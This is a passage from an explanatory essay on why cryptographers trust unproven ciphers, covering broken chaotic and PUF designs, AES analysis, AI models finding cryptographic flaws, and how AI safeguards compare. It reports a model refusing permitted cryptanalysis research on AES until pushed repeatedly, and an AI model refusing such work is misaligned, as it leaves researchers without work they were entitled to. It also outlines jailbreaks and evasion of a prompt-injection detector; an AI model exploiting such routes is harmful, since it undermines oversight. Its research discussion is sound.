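Twelve applications turn 0.2357 into 0.5728 and 0.2358 into 0.1632. The difference between the two values doubles at every step, so it has grown 4,096-fold. To make a cipher, the sender writes down a 0 after each step if the value is at most one half and a 1 if it is higher. The sender then flips each message bit that lines up with a 1 in this keystream, and a recipient with the same key flips those bits back.

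A computer can't run this map properly, because it stores only a limited number of digits. With four binary digits, every value is a number of sixteenths, and a sequence might run

$$\tfrac{3}{16} \to \tfrac{6}{16} \to \tfrac{12}{16} \to \tfrac{8}{16} \to 1 \to 0 \to 0 \to \cdots$$

Each doubling uses up one binary digit of the starting value, and the chaotic map doesn't replace it. With exact arithmetic on 64 binary digits, the keystream is all zeros after at most 65 steps. Designers avoid this by multiplying by slightly less than 2, say 1.99, so that rounding keeps filling in the last digits. But then the sequence's long-run behaviour depends largely on the rounding, which the theorems about chaotic maps don't cover. The values must also repeat eventually, as Knuth's did. A randomly chosen rule on 32-bit numbers would repeat after about 82,000 steps on average, and real chaotic generators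 have often repeated sooner.

Everett's attack works even before the sequence repeats. The attacker needs to know part of the message already, such as the standard opening of a file, and compares it with its encrypted form to recover the keystream. Suppose the keystream starts 0, 1, 0, 0. The first 0 means that the key lies between 0 and 0.25 or between 0.75 and 1. The 1 narrows this to 0.125–0.25 and 0.75–0.875. After the next two zeros, only 0.2188–0.25 and 0.75–0.7813 remain, a sixteenth of the original range. Each bit halves the number of possible keys, so finding a 128-bit key takes about 129 bits of known message, or some sixteen letters, whereas trying every key would take up to $3\times10^{38}$ attempts.

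This attack works because the map is sensitive to its starting point. Small differences in the key grow until they show up in the output, so an attacker can recover the key from the output digit by digit. Everett demonstrated the attack on a published image cipher. Its designers had not said exactly how to turn values into bits, so he assumed the simplest method.

More elaborate ciphers have often failed too. One uses a 128-bit key and several chaotic maps, but *Cryptanalysis of a chaotic block cipher with external key* shows how to recover the whole key from 120 consecutive known bytes of one message. The attacker can find each map's part of the key separately, so using several maps adds much less security than the length of the key suggests. *Cryptanalyzing image encryption using chaotic logistic map* (2013) reports an attack on another image cipher that recovered part of the key within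 eleven minutes on an ordinary PC.

Attackers can do even more when they choose the inputs. Wang and Yu (2025), in *Cryptanalysis for a family of plaintext-non-delayed chaotic ciphers*, study a cipher that shuffles the pixels of a picture, alters their values, and shuffles them again. The middle stage turns pixel value $P(k)$ into

$$C(k) = P(k) - C(k-1) - K(k) \pmod{256}$$

where $K(k)$ comes from the key. Each result depends on the previous one, so a change to one pixel affects that pixel and all those after it.

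The attacker encrypts a uniformly grey picture, changes one pixel and encrypts it again. Suppose the picture has nine pixels and six differ between the two encrypted versions. The changed pixel must have been fourth after the first shuffle, because only a change in fourth place affects exactly six pixels. The final shuffle moves those six pixels but doesn't change their number. Repeating this for every pixel reveals the whole first shuffle.

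The attacker then asks for the decryption of an all-zero picture. Shuffling zeros has no effect, so every $C(k)$ is zero and the equation reduces to $K(k) = P(k)$. After undoing the first shuffle, the attacker can read the key values from the decrypted picture and then work out the final shuffle. For a 256 by 256 pixel picture, the attack needs about 65,500 chosen pictures, which is practical with a program.

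### Weak ciphers with excellent statistics

Wang and Yu chose a cipher with several known weaknesses and ran the usual tests on it. Designers of chaotic ciphers typically check that neighbouring pixels of an encrypted picture are uncorrelated, that all brightness levels are about equally common, and that changing one pixel of the original changes nearly the whole encrypted picture. The cipher did well on all three tests. Encryption reduced the correlation between horizontal neighbours in one picture from 0.90 to −0.01, and a one-pixel change to the original altered more than 99% of the encrypted pixels.

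However, they took these measurements after two passes through the cipher, and the attack that counts changed pixels works against only one pass. Wang and Yu also give an attack on a class of designs with more stages, so the general point still holds. That attack needs one chosen picture per pixel, plus one more. They attribute the good scores to the term $C(k-1)$, which spreads every change onwards whether or not the cipher is secure.

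In *Weaknesses in Security Considerations Related to Chaos-Based Image Encryption*, Hütter, Preishuber and colleagues (2016) invented deliberately weak ciphers and compared them with a chaotic cipher on 128 pictures, using 100 random keys for each. One weak cipher takes the 32 bits that follow the current bit, flips those where the key has a 1, and flips the current bit if the result contains an odd number of ones. Flipping an even number of bits never changes whether the count of ones is odd, and flipping an odd number always does. The key therefore affects the output only through whether it contains an odd or even number of ones, so an attacker who knows the key's length has two possibilities to try.

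This cipher scored best on two popular measures of how much the encrypted picture differs from the original. Another bad cipher changed over 99% of pixels but left the face in a well-known test portrait recognisable.

The bad ciphers did not pass every test. For instance, the chaotic cipher was better at removing correlations between neighbouring pixels. Hütter and colleagues also compared each encrypted picture with its original, whereas designers usually compare the encryptions of two nearly identical pictures. The cipher with two effective keys would fail the usual comparison, since each encrypted bit depends on only 33 original bits. But Wang and Yu's cipher did well on it, so the two studies together cover most of the tests in common use.

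Preishuber, Hütter and colleagues (2018) developed this argument in *Depreciating Motivation and Empirical Security Analysis of Chaos-Based Image and Video Encryption*, concluding that a secure cipher has to pass statistical tests, but that an insecure one can pass them too. A statistical test checks the output for a few familiar patterns, while an attacker can look for any pattern, including one that appears only in the encryptions of carefully chosen pictures.

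Researchers in chaos-based cryptography have been slow to act on this. *Towards Analyzable Design Paradigms for Chaos-Based Cryptographic Primitives* (2025) reviewed 14 recent designs and found that many were still too complicated for outsiders to analyse, so their designers had little except statistical tests to support them. A 2026 paper on video encryption, *A Method for Securely Transmitting Large Video Files Using Chaotic Compression*, still cites the unpredictability of chaotic systems as a reason to consider them suitable for secure encryption.

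Chaos doesn't make a cipher insecure, though, and Wang and Yu blame the failures on hasty design. In their replacement, each output depends on earlier pixels of the original image as well, which blocks two of the attacks they discuss. They also make the much broader claim that it resists "various cryptanalytic attacks", but similar claims were once made for most of the broken ciphers.

Everett offers a more promising candidate, which runs several chaotic maps side by side from different secret starting points and reveals only which map currently has the lowest value. Knowing that one value is lower than another doesn't confine either to a fixed range, so the halving attack doesn't apply directly. Everett knows of no way to break it and presents it as an open problem rather than a finished cipher. Some of his evidence that the problem is hard comes from statistical tests on a two-map version,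 which are weak support by his own standards.

The review of 14 designs takes the opposite approach and uses less chaos. Its simple image cipher scores about as well as the complicated ones, and replacing the chaotic map with another makes hardly any difference. It also proposes a cipher with a conventional structure, for which outsiders can calculate a limit on one important kind of attack. The attacker sends pairs of messages with a chosen difference and hopes that the difference will pass through the cipher in a predictable way. If each chaotic component lets this happen with probability at most $p$, and the difference must pass through at least $a$ of them, then a standard estimate of the chance that it follows any one path through the whole cipher is at most

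$$p^a$$

Nobody could do this calculation for the complicated designs. Other attacks may still break a cipher with such a limit, but critics have a definite claim to check.

### Two networks that agree on a key

A group of physicists proposed in 2002 that two people could agree on a secret key over a public line by letting two neural networks train each other. Each person has a network called a tree parity machine, made up of $K$ units with $N$ weights each. The weights are whole numbers from $-L$ to $L$, and both people start with secret random ones. At every step both networks receive the same public random inputs, and each unit computes the sign of a weighted sum:

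$$\sigma_k = \mathrm{sgn}(w_k \cdot x_k), \qquad \tau = \sigma_1\sigma_2\cdots\sigma_K$$

The partners announce only the product $\tau$. If their products agree, each adjusts the weights of the units whose sign matches $\tau$. Otherwise, neither changes any weights. Eventually the two sets of weights become identical and serve as the key. With $K=3$, $N=100$ and $L=3$, there are $7^{300}$ possible sets of weights, or about $3\times10^{253}$.

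An eavesdropper hears the inputs and the products but not the sign of each unit. When three units give a product of $+1$, four combinations of signs are possible, so the eavesdropper doesn't know which weights have changed. A third network trained on the public messages can't influence the partners, while the partners adjust to each other. *Dynamics of neural cryptography* reports that the partners therefore synchronise much faster than a listener can learn.

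That comparison assumes that the eavesdropper does roughly what the partners do. In 2002, Alexander Klimov, Anton Mityagin and Adi Shamir broke the scheme with three attacks that work differently. Their genetic attack keeps a population of networks, creates a copy for each combination of signs that fits the announced product, and discards the copies that predict later products badly. Their geometric attack uses one network. When its product is wrong, at least one of its units must have the wrong sign, so the attacker flips the sign of the unit whose sum is closest to zero, which is the most likely to be wrong. The third attack keeps a probability for every possible value of every weight and updates these probabilities as new products arrive.

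Supporters responded by making $L$ larger. The partners' work grows only as about the square of $L$, while *Neural cryptography with queries* says that an attacker's chance of success falls exponentially with $L$. *Dynamics of neural cryptography* therefore likens $L$ to the key length of an ordinary cipher. *Genetic attack on neural cryptography* found that a combination of the geometric and genetic attacks needs exponentially more networks as $L$ grows.

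But researchers had found the exponential law by measuring particular attacks, and it holds only for attacks that behave like those. In 2004 a team that included two of the scheme's inventors described an attack in which a group of networks pool their guesses, and its success did not fall as $L$ grew. The inventors' group then changed the protocol so that the partners choose the inputs instead of using random ones.

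*Neural Synchronization based Secret Key Exchange over Public Channels* (2015) describes a later variant with a different kind of network, which an attack published in 2012 showed to be vulnerable. *Authenticated tree parity machine key exchange* describes another variant, which keeps the inputs secret, and claims that it prevents all attacks known at the time. Even if it does, the partners must already share a secret to generate the same hidden inputs, so this variant no longer solves the original problem, in which two people start without a shared secret.

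*Neural Synchronization and Cryptography* (2007) says that a clever attack might one day break neural cryptography completely, and correctly adds that every cipher except the one-time pad carries this risk. But the risk is larger for some ciphers than for others, and three attacks defeated neural cryptography in the year it was introduced.

### Chips that nobody can copy

A physical unclonable function, or PUF, is an object that responds to each input, or challenge, in a way that depends on random variations in its manufacture. It might be a piece of transparent plastic full of tiny specks that scatter laser light, or a chip whose wires carry signals at slightly different speeds. A bank could put such a chip in a card, record its responses to many random challenges, and later check the card by repeating one of the challenges. Even the manufacturer can't make a second chip with the same variations,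 but an attacker could impersonate the card without one if a program can predict the original chip's responses.

In the common arbiter PUF, two electrical signals race through a row of perhaps 64 stages. Each bit of the challenge determines whether the signals go straight through a stage or swap tracks, and the chip answers 1 or 0 depending on which track's signal arrives first. Let $\Delta_i$ be the lead of the top track after stage $i$, and let $s_i$ be $1$ if the signals go straight and $-1$ if they swap. A swap puts the leading signal on the other track, which reverses the sign of the lead, and each stage adds a small delay of its own:

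$$\Delta_i = s_i\,\Delta_{i-1} + a_i + b_i s_i$$

The numbers $a_i$ and $b_i$ describe the accidents of manufacture in stage $i$. Working through all $n$ stages gives

$$\Delta_n = \sum_{i=1}^{n+1} w_i\,\varphi_i, \qquad \varphi_i = s_i s_{i+1}\cdots s_n, \quad \varphi_{n+1} = 1$$

where each $w_i$ combines the accidents of neighbouring stages. This is the additive delay model. Anyone who knows the challenge can calculate every $\varphi_i$, so only the weights are unknown. A chip with 64 stages accepts $2^{64}$ different challenges, about 18 billion billion, but 65 weights determine all its answers. It is a linear filter with yes-or-no answers, the kind of mechanism that an attacker can copy with a few thousand queries.

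In *Modeling Attacks on Physical Unclonable Functions* (2010), Ulrich Rührmair and colleagues exploited this weakness in simulated chips with 64 stages. They estimated the weights with logistic regression, a standard statistical method. About 2,600 challenges and answers were enough to predict 99% of new answers, and about 18,000 were enough to predict 99.9%. The calculation took less than a second. Later work confirmed that such attacks also succeed on real chips.

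Designers responded by putting several rows of stages on one chip, which outputs 1 only if an odd number of rows give a 1. This XOR arbiter PUF is no longer a linear filter and is much harder to model. Rührmair and colleagues needed about 12,000 challenges to reach 99% accuracy with four rows, and about 200,000 challenges and 31 hours of computing with six.

A designer can't keep adding rows, however, because heat and electrical noise sometimes change the result of a close race. If each row gives its usual answer 95% of the time, the combined answer of ten rows is the usual one only

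$$\tfrac12\left(1 + 0.9^{10}\right) \approx 67\%$$

of the time. In 2015 Georg Becker turned this noise into an attack. An attacker who repeats a challenge and gets varying answers learns that at least one row had a close race. With enough such observations, the attacker can model the rows one at a time, so the work grows roughly in proportion to the number of rows instead of exploding.

One defence is to repeat each challenge several times inside the chip and output only the majority answer, which hides most of the variation. *A novel reliability attack of Physical Unclonable Functions* (2024) found that this protected against a group of existing attacks, then developed a new attack that represents the noise differently. *Breaking XOR Arbiter PUFs with Chosen Challenge Attack* (2023) gets similar information by changing challenges slightly instead of repeating them, so a chip that refuses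 repeated challenges is also vulnerable. Another design, the Interpose PUF, came out in 2018 with a claim to resist the best machine-learning attacks, but other researchers broke it within two years.

Researchers still publish new designs before anyone has attacked them properly. *PA-PUF* (2022) acknowledges that machine learning can model nearly all PUFs based on delays, then proposes another and leaves a detailed study of such attacks for future work. Other researchers have tried to find the point at which modelling stops being practical. *A New Security Boundary of Component Differentially Challenged XOR PUFs* (2022) does this for chips that send a different challenge to each row, and *Unified Framework for Qualifying Security Boundary of PUFs Against Machine Learning Attacks* (2026) aims to provide a common way to judge PUFs in general. Such a boundary is more useful than a claim that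 a design is secure, because a user can compare it with what an attacker could collect.

The best case for PUFs depends on limiting how many answers an attacker can collect. If a reader checks a card with 100 challenges per visit, an eavesdropper has to record about 120 visits to collect the 12,000 answers that Rührmair and colleagues used against four rows, and about 2,000 visits to collect enough for six rows. A chip that stops answering after a few hundred visits could therefore be safe from the 2010 attack if it has six rows but not if it has four, although a newer attack may need fewer answers. If a chip answers unlimited challenges from anyone, a thief with a card reader can quickly collect enough answers to attack either design.

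The most cautious designs keep the answers inside the chip, which uses them only to generate an ordinary secret key. An eavesdropper therefore has no challenges and answers from which to build a model. An attacker must instead take physical measurements of the chip, such as its power consumption, or attack the cipher that uses the key.

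## How did cryptographers come to trust designs they cannot prove secure?

The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) protects much of the world's web traffic, and nobody has proved that it is secure. AES is a block cipher, which uses a secret key to scramble data 16 bytes at a time, and the recipient needs the key to unscramble it. NIST adopted AES in 2001, and nobody has published a practical attack on the full cipher since.

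A reduction would need a clean mathematical problem inside the cipher, such as factoring in Rabin's scheme. *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (Aumasson, 2026) explains that designers of ciphers like AES try to remove such structure because attackers could exploit it too. Its example is VSH, a hash function (a program that condenses any message into a short fingerprint). VSH came with a proof that finding two messages with the same fingerprint is hard, but its structure let an attacker work back from a fingerprint to a message.

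Cryptographers therefore need other reasons to trust a cipher, and the broken chaotic ciphers show that complexity alone isn't one.

### A round simple enough to analyse

AES arranges its 16 bytes in a four-by-four square and repeats one short routine, called a round. The version with a 128-bit key, AES-128, has ten rounds. Each round does the following:

1. It replaces every byte with another, using a fixed table called the S-box.
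2. It shifts each row of the square sideways by a different number of places.
3. It mixes the four bytes in each column together, except in the last round.
4. It combines every byte with material from the key.

Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, who designed the cipher, chose these steps so that they could calculate its resistance to known attacks. One such attack tracks a chosen difference between two messages as they pass through the cipher. The chance that the difference follows any one path is again at most $p^a$, with S-boxes as the components.

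A given difference going into an S-box produces a given difference coming out for at most 4 of the 256 possible bytes, so $p = 4/256 = 2^{-6}$. The mixing step guarantees that if two versions of a column differ at all, they differ in at least five of the eight bytes that go in and come out. The row shift sends the four bytes of a column to four different columns, so the same count of five applies again to whole columns. Over four rounds, a difference therefore passes through at least $5 \times 5 = 25$ S-boxes, and

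$$p^a = (2^{-6})^{25} = 2^{-150}$$

Only $2^{127}$ pairs of blocks have any given difference, so even an attacker who encrypted every possible block would have about a one in eight million chance of seeing any pair follow the path.

This calculation assumes the rounds are independent and follows one path at a time, although several paths can lead to the same result. It also covers only one kind of attack. Aumasson argues that most attacks on such ciphers are variants of this one, which would make the calculation more reassuring than it looks. But other methods still work against seven rounds, well past the point where following a single path becomes hopeless.

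### Attack games and public competitions

Cryptographers define exactly what counts as a successful attack, usually as a game between an attacker and a referee who holds the key. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) turned such games into software. In one game, the referee encrypts whatever the attacker sends, and the attacker wins by identifying the key. In another, the attacker submits two messages, the referee encrypts one, and the attacker only has to identify which one was encrypted. Guessing wins this second game half the time, so the software plays 20 rounds and requires 17 wins. An attacker who only guesses would pass about 0.1% of these tests.

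An attacker can win the second game against a cipher long before anyone can read a real message, so cryptographers hear about weaknesses early. Comparing attacks also requires checking what each one assumes the attacker can do. The best attacks on AES-256 assume that the attacker can get messages encrypted under several keys with a known relation between them. A sensibly built system never allows this, so the relevant attacks for most users are those that use only one key.

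NIST chose AES through a public competition that ran from 1997 to 2000. Fifteen teams published complete designs, and then the teams and anyone else interested tried to break them. NIST eliminated ten designs in the first round, and Daemen and Rijmen's entry, Rijndael, beat the other four finalists.

NIST has since used the same approach for hash functions, ciphers that run on small devices, and post-quantum cryptography, which should withstand quantum computers. Fluri and colleagues collected 183 candidates from the four competitions, leaving out most of the winners. Practical attacks exist against 51 of them, or 28%. Only two of these, SIKE and Rainbow, got past the second round, so the competitions have usually removed breakable designs early.

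### Security in bits and the security margin

A design has $n$ bits of security if the best known attack takes about $2^n$ steps, where a step is roughly one run of the cipher. Each additional bit doubles the attacker's work. AES-128 can have at most 128 bits of security, because an attacker can always try all $2^{128}$ keys.

Cryptanalysts learn little from failing to break the full cipher, so they attack versions with fewer rounds and record how many rounds they can break. The table shows the best published single-key attacks on AES-128 and how long each would take at a billion steps per second.

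| Rounds | Steps | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $2^{16}$ | Under a millisecond |
| 6 | $2^{40}$ | 18 minutes |
| 7, until July 2026 | $2^{99}$ | 20 trillion years |
| 7, since July 2026 | $2^{89}$ | 20 billion years |
| 10 (full AES-128) | $2^{126.0}$ | $3 \times 10^{21}$ years |
| 10, trying every key | $2^{128}$ | $10^{22}$ years |

The seventh round made the older attack take $2^{59}$ times as much work. In addition to the computing steps, the 2026 attack on seven rounds requires the victim to encrypt $2^{105}$ messages of the attacker's choosing, which would take more than a million years even at a billion billion messages per second.

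The last three rounds are the cipher's security margin. A team including Niels Ferguson and Bruce Schneier published an attack on seven rounds in 2000, before NIST had chosen AES. In the quarter century since, attacks on seven rounds have become far more efficient, but no known attack on eight rounds is much faster than trying every key.

Strictly speaking, an attack on the full cipher in fewer than $2^{128}$ steps is a break. Andrey Bogdanov, Dmitry Khovratovich and Christian Rechberger published the first one in 2011, at about $2^{126.1}$ steps, and Biaoshuai Tao and Hongjun Wu reduced this to about $2^{126.0}$ in 2015. The method still tests every key, but it groups the keys so that the tests share part of their calculation, which cuts the work by a factor of about four. It can't cut much more, since each key still needs some calculation of its own.

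These attacks are reassuring because nobody has published anything much better against the full cipher, even though its design is public and breaking it would make an analyst famous. If AES had a weakness that ran through all ten rounds, analysts would probably have found attacks that saved much more than a factor of four. But 126 bits is only an upper limit on the cipher's security, and a better attack would lower it.

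### How SIKE and Rainbow failed late

Two candidates in the post-quantum competition withstood years of this kind of scrutiny before researchers broke them in 2022. Both were public-key schemes, in which one key is public and a related one is secret. Such schemes need a mathematical problem that is easy for anyone with the secret key and hard for everyone else, so their designers can't remove all structure as the designers of AES tried to do.

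Rainbow, a 2005 scheme for signing documents, had become a finalist. Its public key is a large set of quadratic equations with a hidden structure that lets the signer solve them quickly. Rainbow's designers built that structure in two layers to make an older, single-layer scheme more efficient.

In February 2022 Ward Beullens showed how to recover a Rainbow secret key in an average of 53 hours on an ordinary laptop, for the smallest key size in the second-round submission. He found that simple linear algebra, applied to a randomly chosen starting point, reduces the problem to a much smaller set of equations about one time in sixteen. The shortcut relies on Rainbow's second layer and does not work against the older single-layer scheme.

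SIKE, a scheme for agreeing on a secret key, was based on an idea from 2011. Two people each take a secret walk through a vast network of mathematical objects called elliptic curves and announce where it ends. They also publish where their walks carried certain points, which the other person needs to complete the calculation. Analysts had concentrated on the problem of finding the walk from its end alone, which still seems very hard.

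In July 2022, weeks after NIST had moved SIKE into a fourth round, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru showed that the additional points reveal the secret walk. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the attack took an hour on a laptop. The attack relied on a theorem that Ernst Kani had published in 1997, before SIKE existed, but few people knew both the theorem and the cryptography well enough to connect them.

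Most SIKE analysts had studied a harder problem than the one an attacker faced. Rainbow's analysts had studied the right problem, but the usual description of it made the shortcut hard to see. Years of work by many people are weaker evidence that a design is secure if they all start from the same description.

SIKE's failure also shows a limit of the security margin. Attacks on AES need more computation with each added round, so analysts can track how close they are to breaking the full cipher. SIKE has no rounds to remove, and a single paper reduced the computation needed to break it from an infeasible number of steps to an hour's work.

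The competition did catch both failures in time, since NIST had not standardised either scheme. The cryptographer Matthew Green suggests in *some notes about anthropics new results* (Cryptography Engineering, 2026) that more such surprises are likely in public-key cryptography. He argues that too few people have worked on its hard problems for anyone to be sure that no good attacks remain.

### What AI models have broken

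AI models have recently begun to make up for this shortage of people. In March 2026, Mothukuri and Parizi (2026) wrote in *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* that language models fail completely at breaking modern encryption algorithms. They attributed this to the models' basic design and did not expect larger models to do better, but their claim held for about four months.

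In July, Fluri and colleagues published a test in which five AI models attacked 191 cryptographic designs, with two hours for each attempt. Practical attacks on 49 of the designs were already public. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 broke 42 of these 49 and the weakest of the five models broke 32, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, broke nine. The models may have remembered some of the public attacks. About a fifth of each model's successes exploited mistakes in the accompanying code rather than the design itself.

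The other 142 designs had no known attack fast enough to run in the test. The five models broke 14 of these at full strength: ten through coding errors, two through gaps in the specification, and two, SpoC and KINDI, through flaws in the design itself. As far as Fluri and colleagues know, nobody had reported either design flaw before.

One version of SpoC, which encrypts data on small devices, skips a scrambling step when it receives an empty message, so an attacker can recover the entire key with two requests. Two models found this flaw independently. KINDI is a public-key scheme whose designers left out a standard check to save computing time and published a proof that this was safe. Mythos 5 found an attack that exposed a false step in the proof.

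Three of the study's eight researchers work for Anthropic, whose model ranked first. This conflict of interest matters less here than in most tests of AI, because a program checks each attack by running it against fresh keys.

The models did not break full AES or any other widely used cipher in the collection. They also did not find every available attack. AIMer, a Korean signature scheme, was a useful test because researchers published a strong attack on its core in May 2026, after the models' training data ended. The attack recovers a secret from as few as 11 related outputs. Some models succeeded with 25 or more outputs, using simpler methods, but none succeeded with 15 or 11, and none rediscovered the published attack's main idea.

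### HAWK and the reduced-round records

HAWK, another signature scheme, is a more worrying case because it had survived two rounds and two years of expert review in a NIST competition. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview found a much better attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. The researcher who supervised it was not an expert in this kind of mathematics. According to Aumasson, the attack lowers the security of the smaller proposed version from its target of 128 bits to at most 108.

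That version remains impractical to attack, but the attack works on a weaker one that HAWK's designers had published as a challenge. The Hacker News' *Claude AI Just Cracked a Post-Quantum Test Scheme* (2026) puts the expected time at three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of symmetry would weaken HAWK, but the model found one that an attacker could use, which they had not. Green points out that the attack used tools experts already had, only more thoroughly, and needed no fundamentally new mathematics.

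AES held up much better. The same model made the best attack of its type on seven-round AES between 200 and 800 times faster, depending on the measure of running time. (The two figures for seven rounds in the table above come from different sources and imply a slightly larger factor of about 1,000.) Nobody can run an attack of that size, so its running time had to be calculated on paper, and two Anthropic researchers spent nearly a month checking the calculation. Aumasson thinks the more important result may be that the model found nothing stronger.

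Attacks improved more on less studied ciphers. LEA, a cipher for small devices, has 24 rounds, and the best published attack on 13 of them needed $2^{98}$ pairs of messages. An attack in Anthropic's preliminary results needs fewer than $2^{30}$ encrypted messages and takes under an hour on a desktop computer. The other 11 rounds still protect the full cipher, but the first 13 were far easier to break than the published attacks had suggested.

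Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?*, report 13 practical attacks that AI models developed for under $1,000 in model fees, not counting the computing power needed to run the attacks. One solved a public challenge open since 2011 by finding two messages with the same fingerprint under six rounds of a small relative of the hash function SHA-3. SHA-3 itself has 24 rounds. Another attack found two such messages on a laptop for a hash function built from seven rounds of AES. The best earlier method needed about $2^{56}$ steps.

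In that second attack the attacker also controls the cipher's key, so it doesn't help anyone read messages encrypted with seven-round AES. Liu and colleagues say that such results measure security margins and do not reveal a weakness in the full designs.

### What failed attempts are worth

The case for AES rests largely on the fact that many experts have tried to break it and failed. A simple calculation shows when this is good evidence. Let $r$ be the probability, before anyone has tried, that a design has a practical flaw, and let $q$ be the chance that one serious attempt would find it. After $n$ independent failures, the probability that a flaw exists is

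$$\frac{r(1-q)^n}{r(1-q)^n + 1 - r}$$

With $r = 0.5$ and $q = 0.1$, for instance, twenty failures reduce the probability from 50% to about 11%.

Now suppose that the experts all use the same methods, and that those methods cannot detect half of all possible flaws. After twenty failed attacks, the probability that the design is flawed is still about 36%, and further attempts by the same experts can never bring it below 33%. But if twenty attackers without that blind spot also fail, the probability falls to about 6%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a new kind of attacker can be so useful, both for finding flaws that others overlooked and because a failed attack by one is stronger evidence of security than another failure by the same experts.

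AI models have so far exposed weaknesses in some designs and failed to break others. HAWK, SpoC and LEA were weaker than their records suggested, and other designs that few people have studied now deserve less trust than they did before 2026. AES has survived another capable attacker, which is a modest reason to trust it more. In December 2026, Meta added a similar result for AEGIS-128L, an encryption algorithm built from AES rounds. IT Masters Mag's *Meta analiza AEGIS-128L con AI sin romper su cifrado* reports that AI models tried 17 strategies against the full algorithm without success, although they improved on earlier attacks against versions with fewer rounds.

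But the models learn from the same literature as human experts, and the results for HAWK and AIMer suggest that they are better at combining known methods than at inventing new ones. They may therefore find most of the flaws that people missed for lack of time, but still miss flaws that take a new idea to find, as SIKE's arguably did.

A failed attack is also evidence of security only if someone really tried. Anthropic's model at first refused to look for better attacks on AES, on the grounds that nothing easy remained to be found in such a heavily studied cipher. It found the seven-round attack only after a researcher repeatedly told it to continue. Liu and colleagues had the same difficulty with the SHA-3 challenge, and their model made progress after someone falsely told it that another person had already solved the problem. A cipher's reputation can discourage attempts to break it, and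 this probably affects human researchers choosing a project too.

Aumasson notes that most failed attacks are never published, so AES has probably withstood far more attacks than outsiders know about. But successful attackers can also keep their results secret. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency urged the operators of sensitive government systems to move faster to post-quantum encryption, after AI companies had privately reported new weaknesses in current systems.

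Two days earlier, Anthropic had published a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards. According to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, a panel of 21 independent cryptographers found that the attack falls far short of breaking either standard. But a US official quoted in Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* said the NSA's warning concerned a different discovery, which remains secret. The NSA and two other government bodies said recent AI advances pose no "immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography now in use, but outside cryptographers can't yet check that assessment.

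## Does the comparison with cryptography hold?

Cryptographers spent much of the 1990s breaking one another's designs, and then the field settled down as they came to understand how attack and defence interact. In *Attacking Machine Learning Systems* (2020, reposted 2023), Bruce Schneier expected machine-learning security to follow the same course. Once it had, he thought, most attackers would get in through the ordinary software around the model. For example, someone who wants a car to mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign could put misleading stickers on the sign, but he considered it far easier to break into the system and swap the two labels.

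This is already true of copying a model, since one break-in can yield the model file, while copying even a tiny network from the labels it outputs took billions of queries. It fits jailbreaks less well, because the attacker only has to type. Schneier acknowledged this difference, noting that an attacker who feeds a model misleading inputs is using the system as intended, which is safer for the attacker than hacking a computer and probably easier to repeat on a large scale. He also warned that machine learning was nowhere near as mathematically sound as cryptography. His forecast therefore depends on whether AI safeguards share the features that allowed cryptography to stabilise.

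### What counts as a break

Cryptographers define a break of a cipher as a win in an attack game that a short program can referee. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) defines a similar game for AI systems. A referee trains a model, and the attacker then chooses a prompt and a context (any material that accompanies the prompt, such as a web page). The attacker wins if the model's answer breaks a rule $\varphi$, which returns 1 if the answer is correct, useful and harmless and 0 otherwise.

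The game can be set to let the attacker, for example, see the weights, query the model beforehand or tamper with the training data. An extra rule excludes trivial wins, such as training the model to say that elephants can fly and then asking it whether they can.

Models also fail when nobody is attacking them. Villa and colleagues call a system $p$-complete if its answer is acceptable with probability at least $p$, however someone without access to the model chooses the prompt. They then define the attacker's advantage as

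$$\mathrm{Adv} = \Pr[\text{attacker wins}] - (1-p)$$

If $p$ is 0.98 and an attacker wins 60% of games, the advantage is 0.58. A system is secure if no efficient attacker has an advantage above some small number $\varepsilon$.

Taken literally, this definition lets a badly broken model count as secure if everyone already knows how to break it. Someone without access to the model can choose a prompt by copying a jailbreak from a public list. If that jailbreak works 60% of the time, $p$ can be at most 0.4, and an attacker who wins 60% of games has no advantage. A security claim of this kind therefore means little unless $p$ is high.

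A more basic difficulty is that $\varphi$ is "not implementable", as Villa and colleagues put it. If developers could program it, they would use it as a filter. People therefore have to decide who won, and they may disagree, as the US government and Anthropic did over what Amazon's researchers had got from Claude Fable 5.

Even within computer security, ciphers are unusual in having such an exact definition of security. *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* argues that nobody can write a single specification of what security means, so engineers write a threat model for each system and state what the system does not protect against. AI developers can do this too. For example, Anthropic gave its paid testers eight fixed questions and specified how detailed the answers had to be. But such a test makes only a narrow claim precise, and a tester who meets the standard may not have caused any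 harm.

The formal game is more useful for reasoning about systems with several parts. Villa and colleagues split $\varphi$ into two requirements, such as usefulness and harmlessness. A "creative" model writes answers that meet one requirement, and a "boring" model accepts or rejects them according to the other. They sketch a proof that the combination withstands attack if both models do. The designer must still build a boring model that withstands attack, and they expect it to be about as complex as the creative model it checks, so it would probably be just as opaque.

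### What an extra bit costs

Cryptography strongly favours the defender. In *The Intersection of Encryption and AI*, a short piece from June 2026, Schneier explains that an extra key bit doubles the attacker's work but adds only slightly to the defender's. He describes computer security in general as a much more even arms race, in which the advantage can shift overnight.

Most AI safeguards have no key. A cryptographic key is small and separate from the design, so its owner can easily replace it after a leak. A company may keep a network's weights secret, but the weights make the mechanism work. Replacing them means training another network, which may well share many of the old one's weaknesses.

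A secret key is also useless if the attacker doesn't need to know it. Nasr and colleagues got past Data Sentinel without guessing its key, because they only had to write text that left the detector able to repeat the key.

Safeguards also have no known setting that works like key length. Developers can train a larger classifier or show it more attacks, but nobody knows how much extra work this creates for an attacker. A rough conversion into bits shows how large the difference is. Suppose that a filter wrongly passes a share $e$ of harmful messages, and that an attacker keeps trying new wordings at random. If the attempts are independent, the attacker needs about $1/e$ of them, which gives the filter

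$$\log_2(1/e)$$

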